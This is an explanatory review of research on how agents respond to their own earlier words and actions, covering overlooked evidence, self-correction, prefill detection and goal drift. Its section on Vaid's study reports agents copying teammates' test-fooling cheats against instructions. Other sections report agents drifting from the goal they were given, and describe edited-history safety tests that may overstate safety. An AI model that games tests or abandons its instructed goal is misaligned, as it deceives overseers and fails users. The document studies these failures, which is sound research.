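The evidence that bears on an agent's claims usually comes from test results and file contents rather than advice. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in ALFWorld, the simulated home, that overlooked what they had just observed. In its example, an agent sees a knife on a table, writes that it still needs to find a knife, and goes looking for one.

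To follow what the agent takes to be true, they pause the run and add a yes-or-no question about the home, such as whether a key is in a box. The model gives each possible next word a score, $\ell$, from which the software calculates its probability. With $h$ for the history and $\emptyset$ for an empty one, the agent's belief is

$$\beta = \big[\ell_{\text{yes}}(h) - \ell_{\text{no}}(h)\big] - \big[\ell_{\text{yes}}(\emptyset) - \ell_{\text{no}}(\emptyset)\big]$$

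The second bracket removes any general leaning towards "yes" or "no".

They measured this belief at three moments in 100 cases of overlooked observations. Before the action, the agents leaned neither way. The action itself produced the false belief, as the agents already leaned strongly towards the wrong answer before its result came back. The result then moved them only slightly, and on average they stayed wrong.

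The researchers picked these cases because the agent had ignored the observation, so they show how such failures unfold, not how common they are. When the researchers added a plain description of the true state, the agents formed correct beliefs and succeeded more often. The description may have overcome a belief the agent was sticking to, or it may have pointed out a line the agent had missed.

Newer and larger models did much better when they could read the evidence easily. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro explore three rooms containing 12 objects and write down a map. They then moved or turned four of the objects and sent each model back to find the changes, with its earlier exploration still in the context. In one version the model read descriptions of what it could see, and in the other it saw images.

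| | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score for finding moved objects | 98 | 99 | 68 | 83 |
| Score for finding turned objects | 98 | 99 | 14 | 24 |
| Pull towards the old position | 13 | 6 | 35 | 14 |
| Kept the old direction | 6% | 8% | 69% | 51% |

The pull is close to zero if the errors in the new map are unrelated to the old one, and high if the new map still places objects near their old positions. Both models corrected nearly everything when given text, but often kept the old direction when given images. They also had trouble recognizing directions in images. When an object first came into view, they identified its direction correctly only 34% and 44% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. A model may therefore have kept an old direction because it failed to detect that the object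 had turned.

The maps also showed the opposite fault. Even with text, the models' recorded positions for objects they had already seen often got worse from one step to the next. The models were abandoning correct claims without any new evidence against them. (A written map isn't a perfect record of what a model could work out, since the models did slightly worse on later questions when they had to write out the map before answering.)

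*State Drift in Language-Conditioned Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that an agent's written account of its situation became less accurate over time. This is weak evidence about whether a model stands by its earlier claims. The agent ran on a single small model, gemma-2b-it, and some changes to its situation were hidden from it, so its account was bound to become outdated. The study also used text length to measure whether the agent's reasoning stayed coherent.

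In research tasks, agents often leave their claims untested. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on problems from eight scientific fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled each step in the records of these runs as, for example, a hypothesis, a test or a change of belief. The agent gathered evidence that it then didn't use in 68% of the records, never updated a belief in 71%, and revised a belief after a refutation in 26%.

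Some of those agents may have had nothing to revise, because their first idea was right or the task only required following a procedure. Procedural tasks had the highest share of records with unused evidence, at 82%. An agent can also change course without writing that it has changed its mind. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a planning agent that spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. When a protocol required explicit updates, the final verdicts followed the evidence rather than the agent's first guesses.

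An agent can give an answer that contradicts the evidence even when it has not stated that answer before. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reversed the evidence behind the official answers to a set of scientific tasks. Agents followed the reversed evidence in 61% of runs and still gave the official answer in 30%. They answered the original and reversed versions in separate runs, so they had no earlier claim to defend. Their training is a likelier cause. An agent that keeps blaming rates.py after seeing a clear log may likewise be following a strong prior expectation.

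### Three explanations and a test

Suppose the second log line in the rates.py run had clearly pointed to convert.py, and the agent had edited rates.py anyway because of its earlier sentence. The model may have done this because it counted its own sentence as evidence, because it had learned to stay consistent with whatever it has said, or because it took the matter as settled and never compared the sentence with the log.

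The existing results don't establish which of these explanations is right. Confidence rose in the latitude experiment, which fits the first, but the rise disappeared when the answer came from another model, which fits the second. The third can't fully explain the behavior, because Gemma corrected most of the wrong answers that the experimenters planted in the even-number task. But those answers were easy to check, and an agent with a hundred pages of logs has far more to recheck. Snowballing fits all three, since recognizing a mistake in a separate session shows only that the model could have caught it.

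An experiment on the rates.py run could tell them apart. The researcher would fix the history up to the clear log line, measure the claim's effect on the edit by replacing the sentence with neutral filler, and then repeat the comparison with one change at a time:

| Change | Claim counted as evidence | Drive for consistency | No recheck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A note says that a coin toss picked the file named in the claim | Effect shrinks | Effect stays | Effect stays |
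| The claim comes from a colleague who is known to be as reliable as the agent | Effect stays | Effect shrinks | Effect stays |
| The agent must write down what the log implies before it acts | Effect stays | Effect stays | Effect shrinks |

The second change repeats the latitude control but states the colleague's reliability, which removes the doubt about that result. The third change needs careful wording, because an agent asked whether its claim was wrong may retract it in response to the implied criticism. Asking only what the log shows avoids this.

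Wang, Leong and colleagues tested a remedy similar to the third change. Their agent predicts what its last action should have done, compares the prediction with the observation, and then rewrites its summary of the situation. With DeepSeek V3.2 in ALFWorld, the agent had a success rate of 49.8%, compared with 46.3% when it simply reflected several times, and it used slightly fewer reasoning tokens. But the summary also replaced the agent's long history, so the gain may have come partly from removing old claims rather than from checking them.

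## Does it matter that the earlier words are the model's own?

The latitude and Putin-essay experiments give conflicting evidence on whether a model's own words affect it more than someone else's, so it is unclear whether "rates.py is the cause" would affect the agent more as its own sentence than as a colleague's comment in the code. If authorship makes no difference, engineers should worry about unsupported claims from any source, and researchers could learn how a model treats its own words by writing some for it. If authorship does matter, many experiments on errors and claims need to be re-examined, because the researchers wrote the words that the model was supposed to take as its own.

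"Own" can mean that the model generated the words or that they appear in the model's turn. In an ordinary run, both are true. An experimenter can separate the two by putting someone else's words in the model's turn (a prefill) or the model's words in the user's turn.

### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's turn. In one example, the question was 1 + 1 and the answer was 3. When the wrong answer was in the user's message, the model pointed out the mistake. When it was in the model's own turn, the model simply ended its reply. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

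$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

where $P$ is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer. A model that does equally well in both cases scores 0, and one that recovers only from the user's errors scores 1.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, none using a thinking mode. The table gives the average share of correct final answers.

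| Type of error | In the user's message | In the model's turn | In the model's turn, then "Wait" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers to one-step questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| Errors planted in solutions to school maths problems | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Real model errors on harder maths problems | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models usually had the knowledge to correct the error. Results varied widely between models, though. On the one-step questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 98% of the errors in its own turn and Qwen3-32B from less than 1%. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, two commercial models that have since been superseded, also had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%, respectively.

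These results don't show that models are blind to their own errors, because the tested models hadn't written the errors in either condition. Moving an error from the user's message to the model's turn also changes what the model has to do next. A user who sends a question with a wrong answer seems to want it checked, whereas a model that has just read a complete answer in its own turn can reasonably stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't vary role and position in the conversation separately, and limits the claim to conversational role rather than authorship.

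Tsui's explanation is that models have seen too few corrections in training. In five ordinary datasets for fine-tuning, the median example contained no correction words such as "Wait" or "However". In two sets of text from thinking models, the median was 30 and 170. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two sets, and its blind spot fell by 76%. On the school problems, its accuracy after errors in its own turn rose from 2% to 36%. (Its accuracy after errors in the user's message fell from 65% to 56%, which also lowers the ratio.)

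Thinking models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's test, which helps explain why they ignored old errors in the running-total experiment. The error was still in the context in Tsui's test, so the models' training is a more likely reason than the removal of their old reasoning.

The role makes a difference inside the model. Tsui averaged the hidden states for errors in each role and took the difference between the two averages. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state along this difference, towards the user's side, raised its accuracy on the school problems from 2% to 26%. A random shift of the same size left it at 2%. "Wait" hardly moved the hidden state in this direction, so it must work some other way.

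Tsui also tested models on errors they had made themselves. These errors have to come from cases in which the model never corrected itself, so accuracy in the model's own turn is zero by construction. The formula would therefore give a blind spot of 100% for any model that corrected even one of these errors in a user's message. Tsui instead reports how often models corrected their own errors when these appeared in a user's message, which was 4.3% to 10.8% of the time.

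Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of their errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Some of the corrections may be unrelated to the change of role, because a second attempt at a failed problem sometimes succeeds. Planted errors were also much easier to fix. When the error was in the user's message, Qwen2.5-7B recovered from 90% of the planted errors in the school problems but only about 6% of its own, which came from problems it had already failed.

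### A mathematical account

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) try to derive the blind spot mathematically. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's hidden state and ask whether it grows or fades as the model writes. If $h_t$ is the hidden state at step $t$, the matrix $J_t = \partial h_t / \partial h_{t-1}$ describes how a small change at one step affects the next. The product of these matrices over a whole text is $F_T$, and its spectral radius $\rho$ is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. When $\rho$ is below 1, applying $F_T$ repeatedly shrinks any disturbance toward zero.

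They claim that the blind spot exists exactly when $\rho \geq 1$. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" overcomes it exactly when

$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

where $\kappa$ measures how much the word changes the hidden state. The theory makes four assumptions:

- No single step can magnify a disturbance without limit.
- Each hidden state is the previous one plus an update.
- $F_T$ has a single largest eigenvalue.
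- Reinforcement learning changes the model by a limited amount at a time. (Only a separate claim about training needs this.)

The second assumption doesn't hold for standard language models. In these models, each layer adds an update to the previous layer's output at each token, and attention carries information between tokens.

The threshold also fails where it should apply. For a Llama model with a large blind spot, Petrova and Vejsiu report $\rho = 1.31$, which makes the threshold negative, so any word should remove the blind spot. They acknowledge that the threshold is vacuous when $\rho \geq 1$. They use $\rho = 0.95$ to explain the effect of "Wait", but their theory predicts no blind spot at that value. The proof also assumes that an error in the user's message doesn't spread through the hidden states the way the model's own error does, which is the difference it was meant to explain.

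Their measurements are also inconsistent. They report an average blind spot of 64.5% across four models, but their figures for the individual models (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%) average 36%. Tsui's explanation from training data has much better support.

### Text the model generated

*From Simulation to Enaction* examines authorship more directly, by comparing how models respond to their own text and to text from other models. It measures the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token:

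$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. It was three to four times lower on a model's own output than on other text, but part of that gap arises because ordinary web pages are harder to predict than chat replies.

A fairer comparison used five models with 27 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families. All five answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all five sets of answers as if they were its own turns. Every model had its lowest entropy on the answers it had written. If one model's answers had been easier to predict, all five would have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

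The advantage for a model's own text was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew to between 0.1 and 0.4 at about 70 billion. OLMo-3, an open model with published versions from each stage of training, shows when the effect appears:

| Stage of training | Is entropy lower on its own text? |
| --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Essentially no |
| Imitating example responses | Only in the assistant role |
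| Learning to prefer better responses to worse ones | Yes, in any role |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | Yes, by a wider margin |

The second and third stages used text that the model hadn't generated. So a model apparently doesn't need to be trained on its own outputs to respond to them differently, although such training may strengthen the effect.

Much of a model's apparent recognition of its own text may just be a lack of surprise, because that text rarely contains a token the model considered unlikely. When the researchers added an unlikely token to the context, entropy at the next step tended to rise. Shifting the model's internal representation of surprise also changed its entropy, which suggests that surprise is part of the cause.

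A model's own words can make it less certain about what comes next when they are moved to a different context. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B to describe haggis and saved its opening words, "Haggis is". They then asked it to think of a food of its choice and began its reply with those words. The entropy of its predictions over the rest of the reply was higher than when the same words followed the haggis request. Entropy rose in this way in all eight subject areas they tried, which suggests that the model had selected a topic before it wrote anything.

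Llama-3.1-70B could also report that someone had started its reply for it (a prefill), but by a different mechanism. The researchers let it answer freely and then, before it gave its verdict, replaced its stored representation of the request with that of a more specific one. It then wrongly reported a prefill, apparently because its answer no longer matched the request. On its own, the part of the swap that involved entropy and surprise had no effect on the verdict, and the rest reproduced the full effect. A model may therefore react to text it didn't write without reporting this when asked who wrote it.

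A model with lower entropy doesn't necessarily follow its earlier text more. Suppose one model corrects a wrong claim with probability 0.99 and continues from it with probability 0.01, while another corrects it with probability 0.4 and continues from it with probability 0.6. Counting only those two options, the first model's entropy is 0.06 and the second's is 0.67, but the second follows the claim sixty times as often. *From Simulation to Enaction* shows that models react differently to their own text, but not whether they follow it more. It tested only older models on simple prompts, not agent runs in which the model's text alternates with tool results.

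### Copying a teammate's cheat

Other agents' text can change behaviour just as much. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade code written to fool the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

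Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could open a file showing its teammates' earlier code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw an accepted cheat.

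In one of Vaid's experiments, agents saw the same cheat described either as a teammate's work or as their own earlier attempt. They copied it in all 84 runs when it was described as a teammate's, and slightly less often, in 72 of 84, when it was described as their own. In both cases the code was in a file, though, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of text in the model's own turn.

The content of the text mattered more. In the same experiment, agents copied real cheats by other agents in 48 of 84 runs, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. The two sets of cheats used different code, so style may not explain the gap. Still, a researcher who had used only the experimenters' cheats would have badly underestimated how far cheating spreads.

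Agents seem to have taken both permission to cheat and a method from the teammate's code. Permission alone was enough to make some agents cheat. Of 68 agents who worked alone with no example to copy, 30 cheated after being told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats still cheated.

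Vaid also gave agents a second problem with an empty file. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first file had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore depended on keeping the full conversation. But that conversation could contain both the teammate's cheat and the agent's own, and the experiment can't show which one led to the cheating on the second problem.

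### Can models tell that someone has edited their turns?

Many of the experiments on errors and claims edited the model's side of the conversation. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice such edits. They measured detection and resistance. A model detects an insertion if, when asked, it correctly says that someone else inserted some of its earlier text. It resists if it moves away from the inserted text and back towards its usual behaviour, whether or not it mentions the insertion.

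The test used 1,527 questions about trivial choices, such as indie or blockbuster games. Harmful text would make a poor test, because a model may reject a plan to commit fraud simply because it is harmful. The researchers asked a model each question in seven wordings and kept the question only if the model chose the same option every time. For Claude Opus 4.5, this left 652 questions.

They then inserted text favouring the option the model normally rejected. They put this text in a passage of reasoning, at the start of the answer, or in a complete earlier answer, after which the user asked for a final choice. The table shows how Claude Opus 4.5 responded.

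| Where the text went | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier answer | 9% | 4% | 28% |

The model never labeled its own text as foreign. However, it often followed text that it could identify as foreign, and often resisted text that it labeled as its own. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08.

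Detection and resistance depend on different features of the text. When another model rephrased the inserted text without changing its argument, the odds that Claude Opus 4.5 would detect it rose almost fivefold, while resistance barely changed. When the text argued against the model's usual preference instead of for it, the odds of resistance rose 32-fold, while the odds of detection rose less than twofold. Resistance therefore seems to show mainly that the model has a firm preference, and the model might resist its own words just as strongly if they went against that preference.

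How often Claude Opus 4.5 detected the insertions depended heavily on the test. It was very good at spotting inserted reasoning when it could reason before answering. But the researchers couldn't write into its real reasoning, so they put a visible reasoning marker in its reply, and the model cited this kind of odd structure in 97% of the cases it caught. When the inserted text imitated five of the model's own answers, detection fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0% and from 9% to 0%. In a separate test, the researchers asked models only to continue a conversation in which a turn had been replaced, and almost none mentioned the replacement.

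Long agent runs contain further misleading clues. Some models, notably GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini models, were more likely to claim a coding run as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 said that nearly every run was not its own, including most of the successful runs it had produced. The software that replayed the runs had also added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a sign that the messages weren't its own, and its answers changed when the researchers removed them.

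### What this means for experiments with edited histories

If an agent becomes more cautious when it reads foreign text in its own turn, the resulting bias depends on which version of the history the experimenter edits. In an invented example, the rates.py claim truly raises the probability that the agent makes the edit from 0.40 to 0.80, but any change to its turn makes it recheck the logs, which lowers that probability by 0.10.

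| What the experimenter does | With the claim | Without the claim | Measured influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inserts the claim into a run that lacked it | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Replaces the claim in a run that had it | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Edits both versions | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

If an agent is less likely to follow text that looks foreign to it, inserting a claim makes the claim's influence look too small, and replacing a real claim makes its influence look too large. Editing both versions gives the right result, but only if both edits look equally foreign to the model. If the agent is more likely to follow foreign text, the first two biases are reversed.

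The running-total experiment partly controls for this, because Sinha and colleagues used artificial answers in both the correct and the error-filled histories. They also used Gemma and Qwen models, and Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found almost no detection in the two models they tested from those families. However, a wrong total is probably more surprising to a good model than a correct one, so the two histories weren't equally foreign. The experiment understated self-conditioning if the surprise made the models check more carefully, and overstated it if the surprise only made their next answers more random. The household experiment that inserted either failed actions or neutral turns is less affected, because a model could plausibly have produced either.

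The results on correcting claims are less certain. Gemma 3 12B reversed most of the planted wrong answers about even numbers, but those answers had replaced correct ones. Gemma might have reversed fewer of its own wrong answers, because whatever caused those mistakes could still have been affecting it. Tsui's planted errors have the same problem, so both studies probably overstate how well models correct themselves.

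The "xx" that hid the first answer in the latitude experiment could have exaggerated the effect of seeing that answer. There is little sign of this for Gemma, whose average confidence matched Bayes' rule when the answer was hidden and there was no advice.

Some safety tests have a more serious problem. They show a model a history of harmful actions under its own name and check whether it continues. If the model stops because it recognizes that the actions weren't its own, it will look safer than it would be after taking them itself. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of such histories. But the comparison included no harmful histories that it had produced itself, so the 88% could partly reflect a tendency to disown anything harmful. Experiments in which a model takes over another agent's run may have the same problem.

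Researchers can reduce these biases by matching the model's style, removing stray formatting and making a similar edit in the comparison run. They can also ask about authorship in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question doesn't affect the run. Sampling a new output from the model at the same point in the run avoids a problem with copying a sentence that the model wrote elsewhere. "Haggis is" was the model's own text, but it still raised the model's entropy after a different request.

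## Can an agent's past actions outweigh the goal it was given?

An agent can stop following its instructions without making a mistake or believing anything false. Suppose the agent in the rates.py run finds twenty unrelated bugs while looking for the cause of the wrong total, fixes them all, and then starts rewriting the project. Every edit might be correct, but the user asked for one fix to the March report. Researchers call this gradual departure from the instructed goal "goal drift". The instruction may still be in the context word for word, but the context also contains a long record of the agent doing something else.

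If an agent drifts from its goal late in a run, that doesn't prove that the record of its past actions caused the drift. By then the agent has also read more outside text and changed more things in the world, and people may have argued with it about its goal.

### A fund manager with two goals

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of an invented investment fund. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step was one quarter, in which the agent read news and forecasts, looked up emissions, and bought or sold stocks. The companies with fast-growing stocks were all heavy emitters, so the agent couldn't maximise profit and minimise emissions at once.

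In the simplest test, news articles and emails pushed the agent away from its goal without telling it to change that goal. For example, a pension fund might complain that low returns were hurting its members. How far the agent drifted depended heavily on the wording of the system prompt. When the prompt only stated that the goal was profit, the four models' drift scores after 30 quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, where 1 is the maximum. Drift fell significantly in every model when the prompt added that profit was the "one and only goal" and that the agent should ignore emissions.

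In a harder test, the agent had a temporary goal. The system prompt told it to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion, and then to minimise emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The researchers set in advance when the fund would reach that size, from 2 to 64 quarters in, and the agent had to check the fund's size itself. They made sure that by then more than 95% of the portfolio was in stocks that suited the temporary goal. Then they let the agent run for ten more quarters.

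They scored what the agent bought and what it failed to sell, each relative to a baseline run that had only the final goal, no earlier holdings and no pressure:

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e) \qquad GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b)$$

Here $\phi$ is the share of available money the agent put into stocks that fit the final goal, and $\psi$ is the share of its final portfolio in stocks that don't. The subscript $b$ marks the baseline run and $e$ the run under test. If the baseline agent puts 80% of its money into low-emission stocks and the tested agent puts in 60%, the score for actions is 0.2. If the tested agent also ends with 35% of its portfolio in high-emission stocks, against 5% for the baseline, the score for inaction is 0.3.

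Drift increased with the length of the temporary phase in all four models, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o-mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, even without emails urging it to. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for actions in 240 runs, and it showed only slight drift through inaction in the hardest conditions. Scores were generally higher for inaction than for actions. Without pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost nothing that conflicted with its final goal, but it kept more of the old stocks the longer the temporary phase had lasted.

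Remembering the goal wasn't always enough to make an agent follow it. When asked for its goal at the end of one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly described both phases, including the switch to low emissions, but then said it was now choosing stocks purely for growth.

### Which part of the history matters?

A long temporary phase puts more text between the system prompt and the next action, adds more examples of the agent buying polluting stocks to the context, and makes the portfolio more complicated. The agent may also have gone a long time without reasoning about its final goal. Arike and colleagues altered the history in four ways to find out which of these caused the drift.

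| Change to the history | Explanation under test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One user message repeating a single token, as long as the original phase | Distance from the system prompt | Much less drift, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell |
| Random strings in place of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results | Copying the pattern of earlier turns | More drift as the number of noise turns rose |
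| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history given to GPT-4o-mini, and the reverse | Earlier reasoning about the goal | GPT-4o-mini drifted less and Claude 3.5 Sonnet more, but few differences were significant |
| Context emptied, with the system prompt and portfolio kept | Complexity of the portfolio | Little drift, with no clear rise after longer phases |

The repeated-token test is evidence that distance alone doesn't weaken an instruction's effect on a model. But the test is easy, because a model can ignore a token repeated thousands of times in a way that it can't ignore 32 quarters of trading.

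The noise test is the main evidence for copying, but it replaced the tool results as well as the agent's own turns, so it can't separate the effect of the agent's outputs from that of its observations. An agent that replies with random strings also gets the maximum drift score, because it buys nothing, even though it isn't pursuing profit. The test therefore shows that models can start copying the form of their earlier turns, but it doesn't show whether a history of seeking profit makes a model seek profit.

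For each model and score, Arike and colleagues also correlated drift in the noise test with drift in the original experiment across five lengths of the temporary phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had too little drift to correlate, and the six correlations for the other models ranged from 0.16 to 0.89. With five points, a correlation has to be about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and only one of the six reached that. Also, if drift rises with length in both experiments, the two will correlate whatever the cause. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, but later describe pattern-matching as the primary mechanism.

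An agent's earlier outputs may also help it keep its goal. GPT-4o-mini did better with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history than with its own at every length. Arike and colleagues think this is because Sonnet's reasoning contained reminders of the final goal. If so, the earlier outputs helped by repeating the instruction. But a large gap between the two models remained whichever history they were given, so most of the difference came from the models themselves.

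Emptying the context is the most informative of the four tests because it separates the effect of the transcript from the effect of the portfolio the agent had built. The agent still held a portfolio full of the wrong stocks, and with the transcript gone it mostly sold them. So in these models, the transcript caused most of the drift and the portfolio caused very little. We can't attribute all of the transcript's effect to the agent's own outputs, because emptying the context also removed the user messages and tool results.

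Past actions may also help an agent keep to its goal. With the stronger system prompt and no temporary goal, the agents hardly drifted under pressure, and Arike and colleagues suggest that they may have kept to their goal by repeating what they had done in earlier quarters. If so, repeating past actions can either prevent drift or cause it, depending on whether those actions fit the goal.

### Taking over a run that has already drifted

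All four of those models are now old. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested newer ones in the same simulation between December 2025 and February 2026. Their score looks at one quarter at a time, so a model that recovers can return to zero:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{G_t - M_t}{B_t}\right)$$

$G_t$ is the money in stocks that fit the goal, $M_t$ the money in stocks that conflict with it, and $B_t$ the total budget. The score is 0 if everything is in the right stocks and 1 if everything is in the wrong ones.

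GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal of profit during 30 quarters of pressure to care about emissions, but every newer model kept to the goal apart from small fluctuations. The researchers then had each newer model continue one of GPT-4o-mini's drifted runs for ten quarters as if the run were its own. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both been steady in their own runs, generally drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted better with thinking turned on, but they often identified the right goal without fully acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

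A second takeover used a temporary goal, this time low emissions followed by profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the 32-quarter temporary phase and the next ten quarters before a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a score of zero within ten quarters. Most of the others correctly identified the current goal and spent new money on the right stocks, but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited.

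Unclear instructions explain some failures of this kind. "Use 100% of your quarterly budget" doesn't obviously require an agent to sell what it already owns. In the takeover under pressure, GPT-5-mini drifted when the prompt left this open and stopped drifting when an added sentence made the requirement explicit. The same sentence changed the other models' scores only slightly, and it was already in the prompt for the 32-quarter takeover, so ambiguity can't explain most of the failures there. Qwen3-235B, in a run of its own, named two slow-growing stocks as prime candidates for sale and then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders".

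In takeover tests, a model continues from text that another model wrote. To test models on their own text, Menon and colleagues had each one pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions and ran ten more quarters without sending a message about the change. In a separate test of obedience, the system prompt set profit as the goal and a user message immediately after it changed the goal to low emissions.

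| Model | Returned fully to the goal in the 32-quarter takeover | Adopted the reversed goal | Obeyed the system prompt over the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | Consistently | Yes | Always |
| GPT-5-mini | Not consistently | Yes | Always |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with or without thinking | Not consistently | Yes | Seldom |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Not consistently | Usually | More than without thinking |
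| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | Not consistently | No | Seldom |
| Qwen3-235B | Not consistently | No | Often |

How reliably a model followed the system prompt when the user contradicted it did not predict drift well. Qwen3-235B usually followed the system prompt over the user but drifted in most of the other tests, while the Gemini models usually followed the user but also followed the edited system prompt at once. One possible reason is that a user who contradicts the system prompt creates an open conflict between two instructions, which the model may have learned to resolve in training. A history of buying the wrong stocks contains no competing instruction to reject.

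The benefit of thinking also varied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed thinking to adopt the reversed goal, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. In a shorter takeover, with a temporary phase of 16 quarters, thinking allowed Gemini 2.5 Flash to recover fully but didn't clearly help Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In one reversal run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate" and resolved to sell its polluting stocks. It had actually been following its instructions until the researchers changed them. In these runs, the new system prompt conflicted with 15 quarters of the model's own actions, and nothing explained the mismatch. The models that carried on may have overlooked the new prompt, or they may have taken their past actions as evidence of what the fund really wanted. The emails in the second phase also argued for profit. The ordinary pressure runs can't show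 how much of the failure came from those emails rather than from the history, because profit was already the goal in those runs.

### The transcript and the portfolio

A model that takes over a run inherits both the transcript and the portfolio, so these experiments mix the influence of earlier words and earlier trades. When a model kept buying the wrong stocks, it was probably following the transcript. When it bought the right ones but failed to sell the others, it may have been following a transcript with few sales in it or just leaving an existing portfolio alone, as many new fund managers would. In the older models, emptying the context suggested that the transcript was the cause, but the takeover experiments didn't include a similar test.

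*Inherited Goal Drift* also tests an agent that orders the queue in an emergency room. Its instructions are to put insured patients first, while messages and deaths in the queue push it to put the sickest first. The drift score is the number of pairs of patients in the wrong order divided by the largest number possible. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure, every newer model except Qwen3-235B recovered well. Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than running a fund. Old decisions may also accumulate less than old investments do, because patients leave and the agent can reorder the rest at every step. The models' values could matter too, since a model that moves a dying patient to the front may be acting on an ethical objection rather than losing track of its goal.

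To separate the transcript's influence from the portfolio's, an experimenter could give one copy of the new model the drifted transcript, plus a message from management saying it has sold every holding for cash. Another copy would get the drifted portfolio with no transcript, as if a new manager were taking over the fund. Without the message, the purchases in the first copy's transcript would contradict its empty portfolio, and agents do worse when the transcript doesn't match the actual state of their environment.

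More capable models have since replaced GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest models in these goal experiments. GPT-5.1's results suggest that a model can learn to recover from a history of actions that drifted from its goal, but they don't show that its successors do.

### Does drift keep growing?

If each departure from the goal made the next one more likely, long runs would get steadily worse. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift instead settles at a stable level. They measure how far a model's predictions differ from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, when both read the same conversation:

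$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

Here $q_t(y)$ is the probability the tested model gives token $y$ at turn $t$, and $p_t(y)$ is the probability GPT-4.1 gives it. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. With only two possible tokens, it would be 0.37 if the tested model gave them 90% and 10% and GPT-4.1 gave them 50% each.

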